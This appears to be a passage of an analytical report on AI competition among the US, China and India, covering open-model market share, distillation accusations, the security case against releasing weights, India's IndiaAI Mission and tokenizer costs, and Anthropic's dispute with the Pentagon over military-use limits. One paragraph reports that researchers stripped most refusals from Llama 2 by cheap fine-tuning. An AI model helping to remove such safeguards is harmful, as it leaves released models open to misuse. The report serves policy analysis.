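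Data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers pay to use many models, are closer to actual use. OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found in 2025 that Chinese open models' share of the text processed each week had risen from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks, averaging about 13% over the year. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that Xiaomi's MiMo models reached almost a fifth of all use on OpenRouter within 12 months of their launch. LongCat 2.0, from the food-delivery company Meituan, was released in June 2026 and was in the top three by the end of that month.

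These shares exaggerate China's position in the whole market. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices and switch easily, while large businesses often buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Even so, the data show that many developers will use a Chinese model if it is good and cheap.

### Learning from a closed model

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that developers routinely use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models. In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek tested how well this works by training the same medium-sized Qwen model in two ways. With reinforcement learning, the model solved 47.0% of the AIME 2024 mathematics problems. With distillation, which meant training on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, it solved 72.6%, still below R1's own 79.8%. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the existing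 frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists larger figures that Anthropic published in September. The totals cover different periods, so they are easier to compare as daily rates.

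| Company | Exchanges attributed by Anthropic | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

If only 1% of the exchanges attributed to Alibaba were useful for training, that would be 1.5 million examples, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek used in its experiment. But the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much any Chinese model improved, and none of the accusers has published an estimate of that. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it competes with the companies it accuses.

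The American government has made similar accusations. In July, days after the release of Kimi K3, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. CyberScoop reported that the agencies saw the scale of the activity as a sign that distillation was a critical part of China's industrial policy. China's commerce ministry called the claims "groundless and legally unsound".

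Companies have had to do most of the enforcement against unauthorised distillation themselves. In an April memo, Kratsios promised to share information with them and help develop best practices, according to Security Management. Osmonbekov (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that American export controls still did not cover unauthorised distillation in June. Anthropic reported in October that its new safeguards left distillers with 90 to 99% less data. The safeguards blocked fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, although some customers had to update their software.

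Kratsios argued in the April memo that the abilities of distilled models might not last, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If Chinese laboratories depend heavily on American outputs and the safeguards work, China's lag should grow in 2027. A longer lag wouldn't prove either condition, however, because tighter chip limits could have the same effect.

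### The security case against release

A developer can't take back weights after publishing them. It can ban a customer who uses its website to plan a cyberattack, but it can't stop someone from doing the same with a copy at home. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't solve this, because users can train the refusals away. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed most of the refusals from the largest Llama 2 chat model with one graphics chip and a budget under $200.

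The best-known military example also involves Llama. Reuters reported in November 2024 that six Chinese researchers had retrained an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model to gather and process intelligence and answer military questions. They called the tool ChatBIT. Some of the researchers were from the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce this in China.

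The case proves that military researchers in a rival country will use open American models, but it is much weaker evidence that they gained an important advantage. The researchers had added only about 100,000 military dialogues, which Meta's head of AI research, Joelle Pineau, called a drop in the ocean. They claimed that ChatBIT outperformed some other models but did not explain how they measured this, and Reuters could not establish that the army was using it. China's army also has good domestic alternatives now. By October 2025, Reuters was finding references to DeepSeek in the army's procurement documents.

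Defenders of open release therefore ask about marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to what people could already do with other models or an internet search. The US Commerce Department used this standard in July 2024 and found too little evidence to justify restrictions, though it recommended monitoring. That month Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also wrote that rivals are good at espionage and could steal closed models anyway, so closing American models might mostly handicap American start-ups and universities. His argument is weaker if companies can protect their weights well, and stealing a model is still harder than downloading it.

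Developers can also remove dangerous knowledge before they publish. Moonshot said that it had cut hacking data before releasing K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, provides some experimental support for this approach. The researchers filtered texts related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the material, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt, and hacking may be harder to filter out because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming.

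In December 2026 DeepSeek published conditions for its own releases. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes separate assessments of hacking, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek would test models without the safeguards on its website, since people who download the weights wouldn't have those. In each area, the conditions depend on how the model compares with others:

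- **Below the best existing open model:** DeepSeek can publish the weights after routine checks.
- **At or above the best open model, but below the frontier:** it must do further analysis before deciding.
- **At or above the frontier:** it may not publish unless it has documented a sufficient safety margin.

This policy turns marginal risk into a rule, so each new open release by any company raises the standard of comparison. A model that would need extra analysis this year might pass with routine checks next year. The strictest condition would apply only if DeepSeek had caught up with the American leaders in a dangerous skill. The policy may not be final, because DeepSeek had removed the document from its site by the next day, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) by the Chinese news outlet Guancha (观察者网).

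### Whether openness speeds up the country that practises it

The clearest benefit to China has come from its companies learning from each other. In its 2025 technical report, Moonshot described the architecture of Kimi K2 as similar to that of DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot thus saved some of the work of designing a model, and it went on to overtake DeepSeek on several tests. But American companies could read the same papers, and Nvidia relies on DeepSeek's models. India benefits as well. In 2025 the Indian company Sarvam built Sarvam-M on an open model from the French company Mistral, which saved Sarvam the expense of training one from scratch.

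Nobody has measured how many months any of these companies saved. Comparing open developers with closed ones doesn't help much. The leaders have more reason to keep their weights secret, but they also have more chips, so their lead isn't evidence that secrecy made them faster.

Ordinary software provides better evidence that openness helps technology spread within a country. In 2012 the French government told public bodies to favour open-source software. Frank Nagle (2019) compared France with similar countries and estimated that the policy increased the number of new technology start-ups by 9 to 18% a year and employment in information technology by 6.6 to 14%. Software patents fell by 5 to 16%. The policy concerned what the government bought, not what developers published, so the study is only an indirect guide to AI. It is stronger evidence that open models speed up diffusion than that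 they speed up frontier research.

It is also uncertain how much of its lead over its rivals the United States would lose by publishing the weights of its strongest model. Since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, no company has published the weights of the world's best model while it was still the best, and the releases so far have mostly given the leading American companies models weaker than their own.

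## Inclusion as a goal of India's AI programme

An inclusion mandate mainly determines what a government funds, whereas most values constraints restrict what developers may do. Its drawback is harder to see, because it lies in what the resources could have done elsewhere. Money and processors that go to hundreds of small projects can't be used to train one large model. India is the natural place to look for this drawback, because its government has made wide access central to its AI strategy and the country has no frontier model.

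### The IndiaAI Mission

The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion at the time) over five years. The mission pays for computing, models, datasets, applications, training, start-up finance and safety work. More than 40% of the money goes to computing, according to Sahdev's *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026).

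The government invites companies to bid to supply processors and pays part of the price for start-ups, researchers and other approved users. Aryan (2026) reports in *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* that 14 companies had won bids by October 2026. After three rounds, the lowest bids averaged about 115 rupees per processor-hour, and about 140 for Nvidia's H100. Sahdev counts more than 38,000 processors and puts the price to users at about 65 rupees an hour, roughly 70 US cents. Users therefore pay a little over half of the average bid.

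Demand has been weak. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official told Aryan, and the government was likely to encourage suppliers to sell capacity abroad. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports a total of 9.3 million subsidised processor-hours, which 38,000 processors could deliver in about ten days. That total probably leaves out the largest users, since in April 2025 the government promised one company, Sarvam AI, 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million hours. Even so, 38,000 processors provide 333 million hours a year, so subsidised projects appear to use only a small part of the capacity.

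The mission supports 20 models from 12 developers. By early November 2026, Sarvam and BharatGen had each released several, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). BharatGen is a publicly funded group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, and its multilingual model, Param2, has 17 billion parameters. Soket had released EKA-1, and ZenteiQ two small models with 2 and 5 billion parameters. Officials expected Tech Mahindra, Fractal and several others to release theirs over the next 12 to 15 months. Chariot Artificial Intelligence launched its Chariot-1 models on 26 November (IANS, *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission*, 2026). Sarvam's largest model has 105 billion parameters, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 has more than 25 times as many.

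### What it costs to cover many languages

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens, and each token takes computing power. Developers build the vocabulary of the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, by finding the most frequent sequences of characters in a large sample, usually mostly English and computer code. Common English words therefore become single tokens. A character from a script that is rarer in the sample may have no entry, and the tokenizer then splits it into the bytes that computers use to store it. Most Indian scripts need three bytes per character.

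*BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (Shravan, 2026) gives the example of a six-word sentence in Odia, a language of eastern India, that means "Odia is the official language of Odisha state". Sarvam's older model, Sarvam-M, inherited Mistral's tokenizer, which has no entries for the Odia script and splits the sentence into 99 tokens. Shravan's tokenizer has the same vocabulary size but includes 725 Odia entries, and it splits the sentence into 21 tokens. The eight-word English version would take about ten tokens at the usual rate.

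Shravan also measured the average number of tokens per word on about 2,000 sentences translated into many languages:

| Model whose tokenizer was tested | English | Hindi | Tamil | Odia | Average of 11 Indian languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 1.24 | 2.67 | 12.28 | 16.78 | 10.43 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.23 | 2.95 | 4.92 | 7.61 | 5.10 |
| Sarvam-M | 1.27 | 1.94 | 3.59 | 18.18 | 4.87 |
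| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 1.22 | 1.64 | 3.15 | 6.79 | 3.10 |
| Sarvam 30B | 1.24 | 1.39 | 2.36 | 1.97 | 2.14 |

With Sarvam-M, a customer who pays by the token would pay about ten times as much for the Odia sentence as for the English one. The reply would also take longer, and the conversation would reach the model's length limit sooner. With Sarvam 30B's tokenizer, built for Indian languages, six Odia words take about 12 tokens on average, which nearly removes the penalty. Some of the remaining difference in the table comes from the languages rather than the tokenizer, since a single Tamil word can express what takes several words in English.

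Needing more tokens for the same text also raises training costs. Suppose a fifth of the tokens in a training run are in Indian languages when the developer uses Sarvam 30B's tokenizer. With Sarvam-M's tokenizer, the same Indian-language text would take 2.3 times as many tokens (4.87 ÷ 2.14), and the run would cost about 26% more. A developer can avoid most of that extra cost by designing the vocabulary properly at the start.

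The vocabulary has limited space, though, so entries for Indian scripts can crowd out others. Sarvam-1, a small early model, uses 73% of its vocabulary for Indian scripts. It needs 16% more tokens for English than Shravan's tokenizer, and 26 to 33% more for code and mathematics. Sarvam 30B has a much larger vocabulary and handles English as efficiently as its rivals, but it still needs 13 to 21% more tokens for code and mathematics.

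The Indian company Gnani measured what happens to a model's abilities when it learns more languages. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, started from a small open model by Nvidia and did the following:

1. They added 32,000 entries to its vocabulary, which reduced the average for eight Indian languages from 3.55 tokens per word to 2.18.
2. They trained the new entries while keeping the rest of the model fixed.
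3. They trained the whole model on another 1.27 trillion tokens of English and Indian text.
4. They taught it to follow instructions, and then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and office tasks.

The released model gained 5.2 points on a set of Indian-language tests and lost 1.7 points in English. An unreleased version trained with rewards for Indian-language work gained 14.6 points and lost 5.4. These results directly measure how much an inclusion goal reduced other abilities. This trade-off may not apply to frontier models, which have far more capacity to store several languages.

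The last training step unexpectedly raised the share of answers the model gave in English, from 8.7% to 91.7% on one test of reading comprehension in Indian languages. None of the rewards had required it to answer in the language of the question. Raj and colleagues think the model could still mostly read the languages, so the fault lay in the rewards rather than in any limit on what a model can learn.

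### How the models score

Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes the company's models as globally competitive for their class. The first three rows below come from Sarvam, and the last comes from Artificial Analysis's *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026). All three models are similar in total size.

| Test | Sarvam 105B | GLM-4.5-Air (Z.ai) | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
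| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.2 | 97.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 78.7 | 75.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 18 | 23 | 33 |

MATH-500 is too easy to show how much these models differ. Artificial Analysis found that Sarvam 105B completed 1.5% of a set of difficult command-line tasks, compared with 20.5% for GLM-4.5-Air. Sarvam 105B also tended to give an answer even when it lacked the relevant fact. It did better on some other agent tasks, where it beat GLM-4.5-Air overall.

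OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b more than six months before Sarvam released Sarvam 105B, and gpt-oss-120b was already behind OpenAI's best closed model. India was therefore more than six months behind the frontier. An unnamed official told Business Standard that some Indian models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading frontier models, but did not say how this was measured. Sarvam 105B's score on the index was 55% of gpt-oss-120b's. The official may have had a narrower skill in mind, such as speech recognition.

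Sarvam reports much better results in Indian languages. It translated 110 prompts into 22 languages, in both native and Latin script, and had Google's Gemini 3 compare its models' answers with those of other models. Sarvam 105B won 90% of the comparisons on average, and 84% in science, mathematics and coding. An advantage that large probably isn't due to chance. But Sarvam designed the test, and the judge was another AI model, which considered fluency and correct script as well as useful content. Gemini may also be a poor judge of Santali or Manipuri, because it has had little text in those languages to learn from.

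Raj and colleagues compared their own model more broadly with six open models on 35 tests. Larger open models scored higher on average in Indian languages as well as in English. So a large general-purpose model may serve many Indian users better than a small one designed for them.

### Frontier models or wide use

Nandan Nilekani, who co-founded the software company Infosys and led the creation of India's digital identity system, argued in 2024 that India should leave building large models to Silicon Valley and concentrate on using them. Aravind Srinivas, the Indian-born head of Perplexity, disagreed, and in January 2025 he urged India to train its own models too and offered a million dollars of his own money to a team that could do it.

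Nilekani's position fits Jeffrey Ding's theory that countries gain most from spreading a technology widely. A state that wants to help farmers can pay for services in their languages no matter who built the underlying model. Foreign developers are also getting better at Indian languages, even though India does not require them to. For example, Llama 3.1, from 2024, uses more than three times as many tokens per word in these languages as OpenAI's open model from 2025.

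But that progress is uneven, and gpt-oss-120b still needs four times as many tokens for an Odia word as for a Hindi one. Companies have less reason to serve people who speak smaller languages and can't pay much. In Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026), Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam, warns more broadly against depending on foreign technology. A foreign supplier could raise its prices or withdraw its service, and engineers who only use other people's models may never learn to build them.

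In November 2026, officials told Business Standard that they were considering a strict version of this idea, in which they might ask some critical departments to avoid foreign frontier models completely. Judging by the scores above, those departments would have to accept much weaker models for general work. Self-reliance would then hold back the use of AI rather than research.

Sahdev supports public spending but objects to its direction, arguing that computing gets cheaper every year without India's help, while nobody else will collect recordings and texts in hundreds of Indian languages. This is a good argument for inclusion but a weaker one for frontier research, because leading developers have responded to cheaper computing by buying far more of it. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where Is Its AI Industry?*, criticise the government for backing selected companies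 without building the wider industry around them.

Sarvam's business shows how hard it is to choose one side. In November 2026 it opened Token Factory, a service that sells access to its own models and to open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. The company said it was already processing more than 450 billion tokens a day with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Many people online accused it of abandoning its mission (Rai, 2026, *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform*). Its founders replied that the revenue would help pay for building Indian models, that customers' data would stay in India, and that investors had paid for the service's chips. The ministry in charge of the IndiaAI Mission found no misuse of public support (Webindia123, 2026, *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row*).

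There is little evidence yet of what the inclusion spending has achieved for ordinary users. ANI reported 62 prototypes and 20 working applications by August 2026, but not how many people used them or what difference they made. These counts are not enough to judge the government's claim that inclusion and innovation progress together.

### A permission rule that lasted two weeks

India briefly had a rule that could have slowed its developers much more directly. On 1 March 2024 the IT ministry issued an advisory asking platforms to get explicit government permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The ministry also asked them to label such models as fallible and to prevent bias and threats to elections. The advisory followed a dispute over an answer from Google's Gemini about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist.

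Investors and founders objected that no start-up could work this way, and lawyers doubted that the ministry had the power to require it. The junior IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said within days that he meant large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that kept the labelling but dropped the permission requirement.

A rule that existed for 14 days can't explain a lag of many months. It may have made some investors nervous, but nobody has measured that. Since then India has mostly avoided binding rules for AI. Under its governance guidelines of November 2025, it relies on existing laws and voluntary measures and, other things being equal, favours innovation over "cautionary restraint".

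### Between American and Chinese technology

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in a series of international meetings that Britain had begun in 2023 with a focus on safety. India put more emphasis on access and on benefits for poorer countries. The United States and China both endorsed the voluntary closing declaration. Sarvam, Gnani and BharatGen presented new models around the same time (Madgula, 2026, *All About India's Indigenous AI LLM Models*).

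During the summit, India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on supplies of chips and the materials for them. India had good reason to join, because the mission's processors come from American companies. In January 2025 the Biden administration had announced a rule that would have capped India's imports of advanced chips. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply, but the episode showed that the American government could limit India's plans.

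India's relations with Chinese technology are more contradictory. The government banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020, after a deadly clash on the border with China. Yet in January 2025, nearly two years before Token Factory opened, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India would host DeepSeek's models on its own servers. India can do this because the models' weights are open, but any refusals trained into them would remain, which could affect answers to questions about the disputed border.

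Indian developers also build on American open models. Sarvam built its translation model for 22 languages on Google's Gemma 3 (Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3*). Gnani calls its model "sovereign", but developed it from an Nvidia model whose family had relied on DeepSeek's models. Using open models from both countries gives India capable AI cheaply, without forcing it to choose between them. But India still depends on American chips and on other countries' willingness to keep publishing weights.

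### Inclusion, or money and compute

Sarvam published enough detail for a rough estimate of the compute behind its largest model. A common rule puts the calculations in a training run at six times the number of active parameters, multiplied by the number of tokens. Sarvam 105B uses about 10 billion of its parameters for each token, and it trained on 12 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^10 × 1.2 × 10^13 ≈ 7 × 10^23 calculations

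This is less than 1% of the reporting threshold of 10^26 calculations in Biden's 2023 order, which leading American models have since passed. A badly chosen tokenizer might waste a quarter of a training budget, but that can't explain a gap of more than a hundredfold.

The difference in money is just as large. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, a rate at which they would spend the equivalent of the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget in less than a day. If India had no inclusion goals and used the mission's whole computing share, about 4,150 crore rupees, to rent H100s for a single laboratory at 140 rupees an hour, it could run about 6,800 of them continuously for five years. Elon Musk's xAI had 100,000 in one data centre in 2024. Private money doesn't fill the gap either, since Sarvam's 2026 funding round was worth $300 million (Free Press Journal's *Centre May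 Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*).

A shortage of compute explains less well why India has no equivalent of DeepSeek. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million processor-hours for the final training run of its V3 model in 2024, not counting earlier experiments. The Indian government promised Sarvam about 18 million. If Sarvam's chips ran as efficiently as Gnani's, the main training of its 30B and 105B models took only about 1.1 million hours. The rest may have gone to experiments and generating training data, or some of the processors may have arrived late. Together with the weak demand for subsidised processors, this suggests that India also lacks customers and experienced teams. The emigration of researchers worsens the shortage of experienced teams.

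Inclusion could have worsened the shortage of experienced people by dividing them among 12 developers and 20 models. Nobody has tested whether one large laboratory would have done better. China's strongest open models came from several competing companies that learned from each other's work, so dividing the effort isn't necessarily wasteful.

Germany and Japan are much richer per person than India and have no mandate to cover 22 languages, yet no German or Japanese company has a frontier model either. The comparison is rough, but India would probably be about as far from the frontier if it had never made inclusion a goal.

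## Limits on military use

Limits on military use, like the ban on foreign models that Indian officials are considering for critical departments, mainly slow the use of AI rather than research. If a company forbids the use of its model in autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision, the company and its other customers still have the model, but the limit affects what the armed forces can field and when.

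An army can't use a model on the day of its release. It has to sign a contract, approve the model for secret data, connect it to existing systems and train people to use it. The lead on the battlefield therefore differs from the lead between laboratories:

lead in fielded AI = lead in models − own army's adoption time + rival army's adoption time

If a country is 7 months ahead in models, but its army takes 12 months to adopt one and its rival's army takes 5, its military lead is 7 − 12 + 5 = 0 months, so both armies get AI of the same level at the same time. Real adoption can be very slow. Anthropic's clearance for top-secret work took 18 months, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That is more than twice the American lead of four to eight months, although a company needs the clearance only once,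 not for every model.

The effect also depends on how many suppliers set the same limit. If one of four similar companies refuses a use, the army can buy from the other three. If all four refuse, or if the one that refuses has by far the best model, the army has to do without or build its own. A limit can also affect AI development indirectly, since a company that loses military customers has less money for chips, and its policy may attract some researchers and put off others.

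### Google's withdrawal from Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google became one of its contractors. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the work in 2018, and some resigned. Google left the project after what Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) calls "a damaging internal fight", and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

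Project Maven continued without Google. The data company Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence to help officers find and choose targets. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge on weapons, and two of its executives cited the global competition for AI leadership in explaining the change. That December, Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for everyday AI use. Google's refusal may have delayed Maven, though nobody has published an estimate of the delay, and other companies eventually took over the work.

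### What Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. By January 2026 the company's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. They still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. As the California court found, these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the military was using Claude.

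In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake might be. On surveillance, Anthropic thought that AI made things possible that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law. The company also said that dropping the limits would contradict its values, so its position was partly a judgment about reliability and partly a values constraint.

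In his AI strategy for the Pentagon on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every contract for AI services, telling officials to include "any lawful use" language. He also set a goal of deploying the newest models within 30 days of public release and treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI.

The government had practical reasons for its demand. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official said that the two categories had a considerable grey area and that the Pentagon could not negotiate individual uses with a supplier. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. The Pentagon said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command", according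 to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Amodei replied that the limits concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions.

An incident in January made the distrust worse. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt whether the company would keep its software working. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. Michael did not identify any step Anthropic had taken to stop it.

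### The blacklisting and the two rulings

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

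Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies like the Pentagon. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He formally designated it a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

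Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, which reached opposite results. The California court suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. It held that Trump and Hegseth had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising the government, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. It also rejected the designation under the older of the two laws, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. The court stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

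On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation made under a broader 2018 law by two votes to one. That law covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that Anthropic's good intentions were irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had shown that it could not alter or switch off a model already running on military systems. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that are never updated.

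Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring deception and subversion, which did not describe a company that openly enforced its terms. According to Bot Mutiny, she also warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice of agreeing to the secretary's demands or being labelled a threat.

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the 2018 designation remains in force.

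### What the dispute cost each side

Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and its revenue from defence-related customers by 50 to 100%. That was a forecast by a company seeking the court's help, and the March injunction suspended many of the measures before they had their full effect. More than a hundred business customers had asked about the dispute, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. McNamee describes similar decisions by military suppliers in *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

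The dispute does not appear to have slowed Anthropic's research. The company announced Claude Mythos Preview, then the most capable model in the world, on 7 April, less than six weeks after the blacklisting. The National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos around that time, according to news reports cited by the California court.

The Pentagon's main burden was the work of replacing Claude. Scientific American explains that staff have to remove each connection separately, that a replacement must pass strict security reviews, and that operators who know how one model tends to fail have to learn how another does. Michael told reporters in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, according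 to a BBC report carried in Prensa Libre (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). The change therefore took about seven months, roughly a month longer than Trump had allowed.

Accounts of the switch conflict. Michael said that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". But several sources told the BBC that the military was using Claude until early October, including for operations against Iran (吳賜山, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*). Both accounts could be true if the military was later using Claude on systems other than Maven. Parts of the armed forces also moved at different speeds. As early as 20 March, a Marine Corps colonel said in an interview that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*).

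The military kept using Claude during the seven months it spent moving to the replacements, so the loss was limited to staff time and any period in which the new models did the work worse. Michael said there was no such loss, and that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better". But he had led the negotiations with Anthropic, and nobody has published a test comparing the models on military tasks. He also called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake regardless of the dispute, so it may be better off with several suppliers.

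Nobody has identified an operation that Anthropic's two limits prevented. The limits might have mattered later, if the Pentagon had wanted to put Claude into a fully autonomous weapon. The time and money lost in 2026 came from the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon. A quiet change of supplier would have required much of the same technical work, but contractors would not have had to remove Claude from products unrelated to the military.

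Ordinary restrictions on government computers may hold the armed forces back more than either side's principles. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude. The official blamed the government systems' lack of agents and of connections to email and other software. This is one person's impression, but a better model would not remove those obstacles.

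### Official limits in the three countries

The Pentagon has its own policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which it updated in January 2023. The directive allows these weapons but requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

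The difference between this directive and Anthropic's terms explains much of the dispute. American law does not prohibit autonomous weapons in general, so "all lawful uses" includes them. A defence secretary can rewrite the directive, but a limit in a contract would have stayed in force unless Anthropic agreed to drop it.

China told a United Nations meeting in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its definition was narrow, covering only weapons that, among other features, could not be stopped once started, struck indiscriminately and kept learning in ways that could exceed human expectations. Few generals would want such a weapon, so China would give up very little by accepting the ban. In 2022 it proposed separating unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones, which would still be allowed. In November 2024 Xi Jinping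 and Joe Biden made a more concrete commitment, agreeing that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Chinese army also has practical reasons for caution. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of articles by Chinese defence experts for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The experts worried that AI systems were untrustworthy and hard to explain, that the army lacked good data from real combat, and that enemies could attack its networks and sensors. The Communist Party also insists on tight control over the army, which gives commanders a reason not to hand decisions to machines they can't predict. The articles don't show what the army has fielded, and experts who want a larger budget may exaggerate the problems. Even so, the articles are evidence that China's army faces some restraints of its own.

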